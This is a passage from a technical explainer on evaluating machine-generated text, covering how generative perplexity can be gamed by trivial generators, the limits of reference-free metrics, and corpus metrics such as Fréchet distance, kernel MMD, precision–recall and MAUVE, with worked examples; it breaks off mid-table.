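The KL divergence measures how far the generated text is from what the scorer would write, and the entropy *H*(*q*) measures how varied the generated text is, both per token. A generator can therefore improve its score by producing less varied text. If entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token and the divergence stays the same, perplexity falls by 26%.

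Ordinary perplexity splits in the same way, but its entropy term is that of human text, so it is the same for every model being compared. In generative perplexity, the entropy term is that of the system being tested. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows that the best possible score therefore goes to a generator that always outputs the single text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability. A generator that reproduced the scorer's whole distribution exactly would score worse.

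To prevent this, researchers often report unigram entropy as well, which measures how evenly a single text spreads its tokens over the vocabulary. Franca and Tong built four generators to show that this doesn't work. None involves any training, and all produce nonsense:

- **Periodic** lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and then starts again.
- **Mirror** draws common tokens at random for half the text and then repeats that half.
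- **Phrase bank** strings together common five-token phrases at random.
- **Random tokens** draws every token independently from the 64 most common.

The table shows their scores for texts of 1,024 tokens, with human web pages and a trained diffusion model for comparison.

| Text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Human web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Plaid (diffusion model) | 20.7 | 5.32 |
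| Periodic | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Random tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 |

Periodic had a lower perplexity than ten of the eleven diffusion models, and its entropy was higher than that of human text. GPT-2 can presumably predict the second and third passes through the list from the first. Mirror had a lower perplexity than seven of the models. Random tokens had a lower perplexity than only two, and its low entropy would make it easy to detect. On a collection of news sentences, a 64-token version of Periodic had a perplexity of 29.4, about half the human text's 56.9.

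Su and colleagues recommend aiming for the perplexity of human text instead of the lowest value. This rules out the loops of greedy decoding, which have a perplexity of 7.32, but not Periodic, whose perplexity of 19.6 is close to the 17.1 of human text. MAUVE, which does use human text, scored all four generators at 0.010 or less.

Periodic produces the same text every time, and unigram entropy can't detect this because it is computed on one text at a time. Franca and Tong therefore also measure how varied the tokens are at each position across many texts. This position-wise entropy is zero for Periodic, but it doesn't detect the problem with Mirror, whose repetition is within each text.

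A trained model's perplexity can fall as its outputs become more alike. This happened when Franca and Tong gave CoBit-M, a diffusion model, more refinement steps. At 256 steps, it had the lowest perplexity of all the trained models tested (19.3), but its Self-BLEU, which measures overlap between its own outputs, was 0.545, compared with 0.050 for human text.

An ordinary setting such as temperature can also change the ranking. Pynadath and colleagues reversed the order of three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, with small changes in temperature. They describe the models' unigram entropies as within about 0.3 of one another. That is roughly true for two of the three temperature combinations, but in the third the gaps ranged from 0.39 to 0.82, so not all of the reversals came from minor differences in entropy.

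Pynadath and colleagues' remedy is to run each model at many temperatures, plot perplexity against entropy and compare the whole curves. Duo did best when they matched the models to the entropy of human text, and CANDI did best when they matched them to its perplexity. The method assumes that a model with higher unigram entropy is also more varied overall. They defend this by noting that unigram entropy sets an upper limit on overall variety, but the limit doesn't show how far below it a model falls. Periodic, for example, has high unigram entropy but no variety. The curves are therefore more useful for comparing temperature settings of ordinary models than for catching a collapsed one.

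A text can also be predictable and wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, edited human passages and measured how much this changed generative perplexity, in units of its normal variation between samples of human text. Contradictions changed it by 1.1 and reversed causes by 0.8, less than the 1.4 for a harmless paraphrase. Shuffling the words changed it by 46.9.

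Averaging over tokens may be part of the reason. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study ordinary perplexity, which scores a model's predictions of a known correct answer, on the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. They prove that, for a wide class of language models, a model that copies one endless string with certainty must fail on other, nearly identical strings. Its perplexity on those strings still approaches the ideal value of 1 as they get longer. For example, suppose the model copies the familiar string instead of a 1,000-bit string that differs from it by one bit. If it gives the correct value of that bit a probability of one in a million and the correct values of the other 999 bits a probability of 1, its perplexity is only 1.014.

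They also trained a model to tell whether strings contain an odd number of ones. On strings as short as those in training, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and accuracy). On much longer strings, the correlation was positive, so versions with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. These results aren't directly about generated stories, but generative perplexity uses the same kind of average, so a single word that ruins a plot would have just as little effect.

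### Is a no-reference metric a generator?

*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues that such failures follow from the design of reference-free metrics. A text generator can be described as a function that scores every possible output for an input, combined with a search for the highest-scoring output. A reference-free metric also scores an output for an input, so adding a search turns it into a generator. By definition, no other system can beat that generator on the metric. A reference-based metric can't be used this way, because the system doesn't have the reference when it generates text.

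Deutsch and colleagues tested three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model. COMET-QE is trained on human ratings to predict a translation's quality from the source. QuestEval generates questions from a document and its summary and checks whether each text answers the questions drawn from the other. For each metric, they used a simple search to find high-scoring outputs, for example by choosing among the candidates of an existing translation system.

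The searches beat every competing system in every test. For German to English, the best COMET-QE score rose from 0.347 to 0.478. But the outputs often scored only average or worse on reference-based metrics. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but just has a bad hangover. The word for hangover, "Kater", also means "cat", and the search for the best Prism-src score produced a translation in which he has "only one powerful cat". That translation scored −0.4, while the correct human translation scored −1.6 (higher is better).

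Human translations and summaries also scored lower than the output of many ordinary systems. On German to English, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the human translations. The problem was milder for COMET-QE, perhaps because its training data included ratings of human translations.

In the last experiment, Deutsch and colleagues took each metric's highest-scoring outputs and used them as references. The systems' BERTScores against these outputs had an average correlation of 0.95 with their Prism-src scores and 0.92 with their COMET-QE scores. QuestEval had a correlation of 0.88 with a reference-based metric that also uses questions. A no-reference metric therefore behaves much like a paired-reference metric whose reference was written by a machine, and it penalizes a system that writes better than that machine for differing from the reference.

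The theoretical argument proves less than it may seem to, because it also applies to a careful human reader who rates a story after seeing only the prompt. That reader is also a function of input and output, and searching for their favourite story would give an excellent generator. The trouble comes from the metric's mistakes, which a search will exploit. Only experiments can show how serious those mistakes are, and the evidence has gaps. Deutsch and colleagues tested only translation and summarisation, and they judged the optimised outputs with reference-based metrics instead of human ratings. They also cite a study by Agrawal and colleagues, which found no sign that Prism-src overrated systems for resembling its own model. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it did not harm those rankings.

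They advise using these metrics for diagnosis and not as a target. Fluency, for example, has no obvious need for a reference, so a researcher can report a summary's perplexity as a rough sign of it, as long as readers understand that perplexity measures only how likely the text is under one language model. Translation services already use similar scores to flag sentences that a person should check.

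The results above support this division of labour. In Su and colleagues' table, a perplexity of 7, compared with 24 for human text, correctly indicates that the generated text loops. Perplexity becomes misleading when researchers rank systems by it or tune systems to improve it, as has happened with diffusion models.

### Measuring sameness

Even a metric that rated each text perfectly on its own wouldn't detect a system that repeats itself. The average score of a set of texts can't exceed the score of the best text, so a system gets the highest average by writing that text every time. Franca and Tong point out that this is true of any method that scores texts separately, including human ratings and LLM judges. To detect the repetition, a metric has to compare a system's outputs with one another.

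A common method is to collect several answers to the same prompt, turn each into a vector and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. A high average means the answers are alike. Answers that are off topic or make no sense can easily lower the average, so a researcher who treats a low average as a sign of creativity has to remove them first.

Vector similarity also captures only part of what people mean by similarity. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other measures on 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. The table gives Spearman correlations. The last column uses eight annotators' ratings of how alike two answers are in form, collected for 90 of the pairs.

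| Similarity in | With embedding similarity | With human ratings of form |
|---|---|---|
| Use of lists | 0.139 | 0.590 |
| Length | 0.075 | 0.412 |
| Use of headers | −0.020 | 0.389 |

By contrast, embedding similarity had correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 with BLEU, ROUGE-L and a method that matches the two answers sentence by sentence, all of which measure shared information. Its correlation with the human ratings of form was 0.140, which is not statistically significant. Even with the ratings of meaning, its correlation was only 0.417, compared with 0.606 for the sentence-by-sentence method using the same encoder. A single vector for a whole answer apparently loses detail that separate sentence vectors keep.

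Meaning had the most influence on the annotators' overall ratings, but form also affected them. Annotators rated one pair, with an embedding similarity of 0.852, 3 out of 5 for meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall. Qiu and colleagues edited some of the 90 pairs to vary the form while keeping the content, so form may stand out more in these ratings than it would in ordinary use.

The choice of measure affects the current debate about whether all language models now write alike. Qiu and colleagues collected answers from 18 models to 279 questions. They put each measure on a scale where 1 means answers from two different models are as similar as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are no more similar than random pairs. Embedding similarity scored 0.905, but BLEU scored 0.341, use of headers 0.242 and opening phrases 0.115, so the models made similar points in different words and layouts.

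The trend over time also depends on the measure. In five families of models released between 2024 and 2026, embedding similarity between different models rose. But models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the difference between them changed significantly. Repetition within each model increased on 17 of the 22 measures that changed.

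## Comparing collections: Fréchet distance, kernel distance, precision and recall

A corpus metric uses a collection of human texts as the standard for how alike a system's outputs should be, which measuring the outputs' similarity to each other can't provide. It measures whether the machine texts, as a group, could have come from that collection. By this standard, the machine's continuations of the lighthouse sentence should be about as varied as people's, and in similar ways.

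An encoder turns each whole text into one vector, so each collection becomes a set of points. The metric compares the two sets without pairing their points, so it does not score individual texts.

If the encoder reads only the continuations, shuffling them among the prompts does not change the score, even though hardly any would still fit their prompts. Encoding each prompt together with its continuation avoids this problem.

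The comparison also requires a collection of human texts that matches the task in topic, genre and length. If the human texts are ghost stories and the machine writes sea stories, the metric penalizes the difference in subject.

Finally, corpus metrics treat typical human writing as the goal. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, want text that is coherent, fluent, creative and engaging, but those qualities are hard to define mathematically, so they use resemblance to human text as a substitute. Human collections also contain dull and clumsy writing. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion language models, points out that a generator that avoids such writing can produce text that readers like more but that is further from the reference collection.

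### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance summarises each cloud by its mean and its covariance, which records how far the points spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. It then treats both clouds as multi-dimensional bell curves (Gaussians) and computes the cost of moving one onto the other. This is the shipping problem behind MoverScore, with whole texts in place of words and squared distance as the price. If *μ*ₕ and Σₕ are the mean and covariance of the human vectors, and *μ*ₘ and Σₘ those of the machine vectors, then

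*d*² = ‖*μ*ₕ − *μ*ₘ‖² + Tr(Σₕ + Σₘ − 2(ΣₕΣₘ)^(1/2))

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If each text's vector is a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. With means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, *d*² is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2.

The metric sees nothing beyond means and covariances. Suppose the single number measures how dark a story is, and the two collections have these shares of stories at each level:

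| Darkness | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Machine | 1/8 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

People write stories that are either fairly light or fairly dark, while the machine mostly writes stories in between. When the stories are scored on a scale from dark to light, the two collections have no scores in common, but both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero.

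The method comes from image generation, where Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance in 2017, using vectors from an image classifier called Inception. In 2018, *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* and Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly's *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* replaced Inception with InferSent, a sentence encoder. InferSent's vectors are 4,096-dimensional, so the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, all of which the metric has to estimate from a sample of texts. Semeniuta and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, meaning that it is off on average and not just noisy. The bias depends on the sample size, so researchers should use the same number of texts for every system.

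Versions of the metric also differ, which makes published numbers hard to compare. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) uses BERT vectors and takes the square root of the whole expression, which would turn the 2 in the example into 1.41.

### Tests on sentences and dialogue

Semeniuta and colleagues wanted to compare generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce text that a second network can't tell from real text. To check that the Fréchet distance detects missing variety, they took real sentences from a dataset with topic labels and compared sentences from only some of the topics with sentences from all of them. The distance rose sharply as they removed topics, but BLEU and Self-BLEU did not detect the loss.

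They also had people rate 200 sentences from each of nine models for grammar and comprehensibility, from 1 to 5. One GAN produced sentences such as "a young woman is sitting on a into into" and got an average rating of 1.4, compared with 3.37 for an ordinary language model. The two models had almost the same BLEU scores (0.197 and 0.204), but their Fréchet distances were 1.464 and 0.273.

Calculated from the published averages for all nine models, the Spearman correlation with the ratings is 0.80 for the Fréchet distance and 0.28 for BLEU. Two of the models were far worse than the rest, and without them the correlation for the Fréchet distance falls to 0.61. The raters saw one sentence at a time, so their ratings can't show whether the metric weighs variety correctly. Semeniuta and colleagues also warn that a model could get a perfect score by memorising its training sentences and repeating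 them at random.

Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied the method to dialogue in *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*. They encoded each reply together with the message it answers, so a reply that ignores the message can affect the score. They then compared the metric's ranking of dialogue systems with human ratings in six datasets. The table gives the average of the six Spearman correlations.

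| Metric | With BERT | With RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.66 | 0.91 |

With RoBERTa, the Fréchet distance did at least as well as BERTScore on every dataset. But some datasets had very few systems, and one had only four, so a perfect correlation there could easily be luck. On the dataset with separate ratings for different qualities, the correlation was 0.98 for relevance but only 0.43 for grammar.

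Changing the encoder mattered more than changing the metric. On one dataset, switching from RoBERTa to BERT lowered the Fréchet distance's correlation from 1.00 to 0.40. Xiang and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's vectors fit a bell curve better, and a statistical test of each vector entry weakly supports this. But on one dataset the two encoders fitted almost equally well (0.67 and 0.68, where 1 is a perfect fit), and RoBERTa still raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.93. BERTScore, which doesn't assume a bell curve, also improved on average with RoBERTa, so RoBERTa may simply represent dialogue better.

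Text length is a more serious problem for stories. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) found that the Fréchet distance can be sensitive to sentence length, and gave every model's sentences the same range of lengths as the human ones. Pillutla and colleagues had GPT-2 models continue web pages for up to 1,024 tokens. Longer continuations tend to wander off topic, but their Fréchet distance to human text fell as length increased, which would normally indicate better writing.

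The bell-curve assumption alone doesn't explain this result. Pillutla and colleagues also computed the transport cost directly from the sampled texts, without fitting a bell curve, and found the same wrong trend. When they grouped similar texts into clusters first, the transport cost showed the expected decline in quality.

### Kernel distance

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences in shape that the Fréchet distance misses. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two vectors. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

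*k*(*u*, *v*) = exp(−‖*u* − *v*‖² / 2*σ*²)

Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth *σ* sets how quickly it falls. If two collections come from the same distribution, a human text should be as similar to a machine text, on average, as two human texts or two machine texts are to each other. For human vectors *x*₁ … *x*ₙ and machine vectors *y*₁ … *y*ₘ, the unbiased estimate, which *Gram-MMD* (2026) writes out for images, is

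MMD² = (1/*n*(*n* − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + (1/*m*(*m* − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − (2/*nm*) Σᵢⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

The first two terms are the average similarity within each collection, excluding each text's similarity to itself. The last term is twice the average similarity between the collections.

For the light and dark stories, with large collections and *σ* = 1, the average similarity is 0.5677 among human stories, 0.6445 among machine stories and 0.5321 between the two. MMD² is therefore 0.5677 + 0.6445 − 2 × 0.5321 = 0.148, whereas the Fréchet distance was zero.

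With *σ* = 10, however, MMD² for the same stories drops below one ten-millionth, because all the stories count as nearly identical and the difference in shape disappears. With a very small bandwidth, every similarity between different texts is close to 0, because real texts almost never have exactly the same vector. The estimate is then also close to 0, whatever the collections contain.

A common rule, the median heuristic, sets the bandwidth *σ* to the median distance between pairs of texts. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) compared it with choosing the bandwidth that makes a statistical test most likely to detect a difference between two distributions. The two methods chose nearly the same bandwidth when the distributions differed in mean, but the median could be too large when the distributions differed in variance. This matters for text because a system that writes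 competent but very similar stories may differ from human writers mainly in variance.

The bandwidth must also be the same for every system compared, or the scores aren't on the same scale. Liu and colleagues set it from human texts excluded from the comparison, and *Open CDLM* does the same for its metric, Kernel Text Discrepancy. That metric also represents each text by more than a single summary vector. It uses 8,192 numbers to describe how the token vectors vary within the text and adds the vector of the last token.

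Chan, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation*, used MMD with BERT-style vectors on a smaller scale. They compared several machine captions of one image or video with several human captions of the same one, and set the bandwidth to half the median distance. (Their printed formula omits the averaging and adds the similarity between the collections instead of subtracting it, so it isn't safe to copy.)

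They wanted to detect captioning systems that produce the same caption for an image every time. For one photograph, the human captions mention a red robe, a man cooking and where the pair are looking. All ten samples from a leading system read "A woman sitting in a kitchen next to a man." A metric that scores captions one at a time rewards this safe caption because it has something in common with most of the references.

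Chan and colleagues tested whether each metric could distinguish a system's captions from human ones. They reassigned the captions to the two groups in every possible way and checked how often the distance was at least as large as between the original groups. Their new metrics, including MMD, needed fewer captions than averages of BLEU-style scores to detect a difference, and found none between two groups of human captions. Scoring the COCO captions took 13 minutes with MMD, 39 with the Fréchet distance and 295 with MAUVE.

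They didn't compare any of these scores with human ratings, partly because they consider people poor judges of the distance between two distributions. They may be right, but without ratings their test shows only that MMD is sensitive. It doesn't show that a lower MMD means better captions, because a metric can reliably detect a difference that no reader cares about.

### Precision and recall for collections

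A single distance can't show whether a system writes badly or writes too few kinds of text. Sajjadi and colleagues separated these two problems for images in 2018 by adapting precision and recall, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed a simpler version in 2019. Applied to text, precision in the simpler version is the share of machine texts that fall in the region of human writing, and recall is the share of human texts that fall in the region of machine writing. BERTScore also reports precision and recall, but they measure how well the tokens of two texts match.

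The regions are estimated from samples. Each human text is the centre of a ball that reaches to its *k*th nearest neighbour among the other human texts, and together these balls form the human region. The machine region is built the same way from the machine texts.

On the same scale of darkness, with *k* = 1, the human collection has three light stories, at 0, 1 and 2, and three dark ones, at 10, 11 and 12. Every ball has a radius of 1, so the human region runs from −1 to 3 and from 9 to 13. A machine that writes only light stories, at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, has a precision of 1 because all five lie in the human region. The machine's region runs from −0.5 to 2.5 and contains three of the six human stories, so its recall is 0.5.

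Now suppose the machine also writes one odd story at 8, outside the human region. Its nearest neighbour is at 2, so its ball has a radius of 6 and covers all three dark stories. Precision falls to 0.83, but recall rises to 1, although the machine still hasn't written a dark story like any of the human ones. A larger *k* and more texts make this less likely, but the method is known to be sensitive to outliers.

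Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) adapted this version to language models in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. They take 4,000 human and 4,000 machine texts, encode them with GPT-2 Large, reduce the vectors to the directions that hold 90% of the variance, and use *k* = 4. The scores level off at about 3,000 texts. Precision varies more with the choice of human sample (standard deviation 0.024) than with the choice of machine sample (0.005), so they recommend using the same human texts for every model.

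The first test used news articles about world affairs and sport as the reference collection. One simulated system produced only world news. Another produced world news, sport, business and technology in equal parts. The two systems had almost identical MAUVE scores, but the first system had low recall and the second had low precision.

They then had models from 2023, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, continue web pages from the first ten words. Versions trained to follow instructions had higher precision and lower recall than the original models, while their MAUVE scores were similar. Both versions of each model used the same sampling settings, so the decoding method doesn't explain the gap. Larger models had higher recall.

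For Wikipedia-style biographies, adding examples to the prompt considerably raised the recall of the instruction-trained models, up to a point. The human collection contained only biographies that Wikipedia's editors had marked as good or featured, which reduces the problem of treating poor writing as a goal.

The method can also compare two models when no human texts are available. Le Bronnec and colleagues used the outputs of Llama 2 70B Chat as the reference on 50 creative prompts, such as writing about a dream. Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83, so it wrote almost nothing outside Llama's range but did not cover all of it. Precision here measures only overlap with Llama's outputs, not how well either model writes.

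The evidence that precision measures quality is thin. Le Bronnec and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the biographies instead of people, and found that precision rose with its ratings of quality and recall with its ratings of variety. They left the instruction-trained models out of the quality comparison because GPT-3.5 gave all of them high ratings. Their claim that instruction training improves quality at the expense of variety therefore depends on the assumption that precision measures quality.

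Pillutla and colleagues had already tested the same version of precision and recall on GPT-2's continuations of web pages, with discouraging results:

| Change | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Precision and recall rise | Recall rises, precision falls |
| Nucleus threshold *p* raised from 0.9 to 1 | Precision is best at 0.9 to 0.95, recall rises | Precision is best at 1, recall is best at 0.9 |
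| Longer text | Precision and recall fall | Precision rises |

Values of *k* from 1 to 25 gave the same pattern. The expectations were the researchers' own, but human ratings in the same study support two of them, and precision gave the opposite ranking for both. People found text from nucleus sampling more human-like than text from ancestral sampling (*p* = 1) for all four sizes of GPT-2. With nucleus sampling, they also found text from larger models more human-like.

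The two studies agree that recall rises with model size. Le Bronnec and colleagues used larger models and reduced the vectors first, which may have helped, but they didn't repeat the test of decoding methods. Until someone does, low recall is a useful hint that a system is missing whole kinds of text, but precision isn't a safe basis for choosing a decoding method.

Both scores also fail to measure how often a system writes each kind of text. If people write light and dark stories equally often and a machine writes 99 light ones for every dark one, its precision and recall can both be 1, as long as its few dark stories cover the range of human ones. The earlier version by Sajjadi and colleagues accounts for frequency by comparing the shares of texts in each group. It produces a curve of precision and recall values, which vary with the weight given to each kind of error. For this machine,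 the best F1 on the curve is 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

Xiang and colleagues tested that best F1 on their six dialogue datasets. With RoBERTa, its average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.77, slightly above BERTScore's but well below the Fréchet distance's 0.91.

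## MAUVE: the area under a curve of two errors

Nearest-neighbour precision and recall don't measure how often a machine writes each kind of text. MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, accounts for these frequencies. The score ranges from just above 0 to 1, and a higher score means the machine's texts are distributed more like human ones.

### Excess and omission

Let *P* be the distribution of human text and *Q* the distribution of text from a system. *Q* can differ from *P* in two ways. The system can often write text that people rarely or never write, which the 2021 paper calls a Type I error. It can also rarely or never write text that people do write, which is a Type II error.

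The talk *Mauve Measuring the Gap Between Neural Text and Human Text* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) illustrates excess with a text that repeats "The time is" endlessly. It illustrates omission with a sentence about visiting Utqiagvik and Nuchalawoyya in Alaska. A model that uses nucleus sampling may be unable to write such rare names because it samples only from the most likely tokens.

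The KL divergence can measure both errors. For distributions *A* and *B*, it is

KL(*A* ‖ *B*) = Σₓ *A*(*x*) ln(*A*(*x*) / *B*(*x*))

It is large when *A* often produces something that *B* rarely does. KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) therefore measures excess, and KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) measures omission.

Suppose half of human stories are light and half are dark, while 80% of the machine's stories are light. Then excess is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193, and omission is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223.

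If a machine never writes a dark story, omission is infinite, because it includes the term 0.5 ln(0.5/0). For a machine that writes one dark story in a million, omission is only 6.2, although someone who read 5,000 stories from each machine could hardly tell the two apart.

Infinite values are common with real text, because a single unusual word can make it impossible for a system that uses nucleus sampling to produce a given human text. Omission would then be infinite for every such system, and researchers couldn't use it to rank them.

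### Comparing both sides with a mixture

MAUVE avoids the infinities by comparing *P* and *Q* with a mixture of the two instead of directly with each other:

*R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*

λ is the share of human text in the mixture, between 0 and 1. Because the mixture includes everything that either the humans or the machine writes, KL(*Q* ‖ *R*) and KL(*P* ‖ *R*) are both finite. At λ = 1/2, neither can exceed ln 2, or 0.693. For the machine that writes only light stories, an equal mixture is 75% light and 25% dark, and omission falls from infinity to 0.144.

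For the machine that writes 80% light stories, the equal mixture is 65% light and 35% dark. The two divergences are:

KL(*Q* ‖ *R*) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.35) = 0.054

KL(*P* ‖ *R*) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.35) = 0.047

Their average, 0.051, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Unlike the KL divergence, it is always finite and doesn't depend on which distribution comes first.

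The mixture need not be equal. As λ approaches 0, the mixture becomes almost pure machine text, and KL(*P* ‖ *R*) approaches the original measure of omission. As λ approaches 1, KL(*Q* ‖ *R*) approaches the original measure of excess. MAUVE uses the whole range of mixtures, and the resulting pairs of values form a curve.

Djolonga and colleagues had introduced such curves, called divergence frontiers, in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers* (2019). They let *R* be any distribution and looked for those where no other choice of *R* would lower both divergences. They also showed that the precision–recall curve of Sajjadi and colleagues coincides with a related type of frontier, so MAUVE and that curve belong to the same family.

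The best trade-offs turn out to be exactly the mixtures of *P* and *Q*. The proof uses an identity that holds for any distribution *S*:

λ KL(*P* ‖ *S*) + (1 − λ) KL(*Q* ‖ *S*) = λ KL(*P* ‖ *R*) + (1 − λ) KL(*Q* ‖ *R*) + KL(*R* ‖ *S*)

The last term is zero if *S* is the mixture *R* and positive otherwise. Replacing the mixture with any other distribution therefore raises the weighted sum on the left, so it can't lower both divergences at once.

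### From the curve to a score

A divergence frontier can stretch to infinity at its ends, so it has no useful area as it stands. MAUVE first converts each pair of divergences into a point inside a square with sides of length 1:

(*x*, *y*) = (exp(−*c* KL(*Q* ‖ *R*)), exp(−*c* KL(*P* ‖ *R*)))

The constant *c* is normally 5. A divergence of 0 maps to 1 and a large divergence to nearly 0, so *x* falls as excess grows and *y* falls as omission grows. MAUVE is the area under the curve these points trace as λ goes from 0 to 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) added as endpoints.

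For the machine that writes 80% light stories, three of the points are:

| Human share λ | Mixture (light, dark) | KL(*Q* ‖ *R*) | KL(*P* ‖ *R*) | Point (*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.725, 0.275 | 0.015 | 0.113 | 0.927, 0.568 |
| 0.50 | 0.650, 0.350 | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.763, 0.790 |
| 0.75 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.113 | 0.011 | 0.567, 0.945 |

The area under the full curve is about 0.88. A machine that wrote light and dark stories equally often would score 1, and one that wrote only light stories would score about 0.28.

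If the two sides had no kind of text in common, the score would still be above 0. The curve would consist of the points ((1 − λ)ᶜ, λᶜ), and for a whole number *c* the area under it is (*c*!)² / (2*c*)!. With *c* = 5 this is 1/252, or about 0.004. With *c* = 1 it would be 1/2, so even the worst system would score 0.5. Pillutla and colleagues chose 5 because it gives readable scores for both good and bad systems.

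They also state that changing *c* never changes the order of the systems. This is certain only if one system's curve lies outside the other's everywhere. If the curves cross, the order of the areas can depend on *c*. The curves may well have crossed for the smallest version of Grover, a model that writes news articles, because nucleus sampling had slightly less excess and more omission than ancestral sampling. The two scores were 0.701 and 0.700, which are too close to justify ranking one method above the other anyway.

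The Jensen–Shannon divergence determines the area of the rectangle between the two axes and the curve's point at λ = 1/2, which is *x* × *y* = exp(−2*c* JS). In the example this is 0.763 × 0.790, or 0.60, and MAUVE adds the rest of the area under the curve. The extra area may not matter for ranking systems. In Pillutla and colleagues' 2023 follow-up, the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranked the GPT-2 systems in exactly the same order as MAUVE when both grouped texts by the same method.

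The single score can't show which error a system makes, because swapping *P* and *Q* leaves it unchanged. A score of 0.28 could come from a machine that writes only light stories when people write both kinds, or from a machine that writes both kinds when people write only light ones.

Even the full curve needs careful interpretation, because excess doesn't necessarily mean bad writing. The machine that writes only light stories could have perfect precision, since people write them too. But because it writes light stories twice as often as people do, it has an excess of 0.288 at λ = 1/2, which is twice its omission of 0.144.

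### From texts to cluster counts

Nobody knows the probability that a person would write a particular 700-word text, and the sum in the KL divergence would have to cover every possible text. MAUVE therefore estimates the curve from samples, after sorting the texts into a manageable number of groups. In the 2021 experiments, Pillutla and colleagues used these steps:

1. Collect 5,000 human texts and 5,000 machine texts. In the main experiment, GPT-2 received the first 35 tokens of a web page and continued it, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens (about 750 words). The prompt counts as part of both the human text and the machine text.
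2. Turn each text into one vector with GPT-2 Large.
3. Reduce the vectors to the directions that hold 90% of their variance, and scale each one to length 1.
4. Sort all 10,000 vectors together into 500 clusters with k-means. This method places 500 centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
5. Count the share of the human texts and the share of the machine texts in each cluster.
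6. Compute the two divergences and the resulting point for a series of evenly spaced values of λ.
7. Calculate the area under the points numerically.

After step 5, the calculation is the same as for the light and dark stories, with 500 kinds of text instead of two. The two collections are clustered together because their shares are comparable only if both use the same groups. A loop that no person would write can end up in a cluster that holds only machine texts, which raises excess.

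K-means starts from random centres, so the researchers ran it five times and kept the tightest clustering. Once the vectors were computed, the calculation took one to three minutes on a single processor core. According to *Detailed API*, the MAUVE software's documentation, the defaults are still GPT-2 Large, 1,024 tokens and *c* = 5, with 25 points on the curve.

The 2023 version adds half a text to each side's count in every cluster. It does this because some clusters contain texts from only one side, and a count of zero in a sample doesn't prove that the true probability is zero. With 5,000 texts per side and 500 clusters, a side with no texts in a cluster gets a share of 0.5/5,250, or about 0.0001, instead of 0.

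This left the order of the GPT-2 systems unchanged but raised all of their scores. For GPT-2 XL, the largest model, the score with nucleus sampling rose from 0.940 to 0.955, and the score with greedy decoding roughly doubled from 0.016 to 0.033. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. The number of clusters, the number of texts and the encoder also affect the score.

### Decoding methods

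Pillutla and colleagues first checked whether MAUVE reproduces earlier findings about generated text. If it does, greedy decoding should score worst, and nucleus sampling should score higher than ancestral sampling.

The MAUVE paper also introduces a decoder designed to exploit generative perplexity. It picks the first 15% of a text's tokens completely at random, then chooses each later token to keep the perplexity of the text so far as close as possible to that of human text. The resulting text is unintelligible.

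The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL on web pages. The last column is the share of four-token sequences that are distinct, counted across all of a system's texts.

| Text | MAUVE | Generative perplexity | Texts that end in repetition | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.016 | 1.28 | 86% | 12% |
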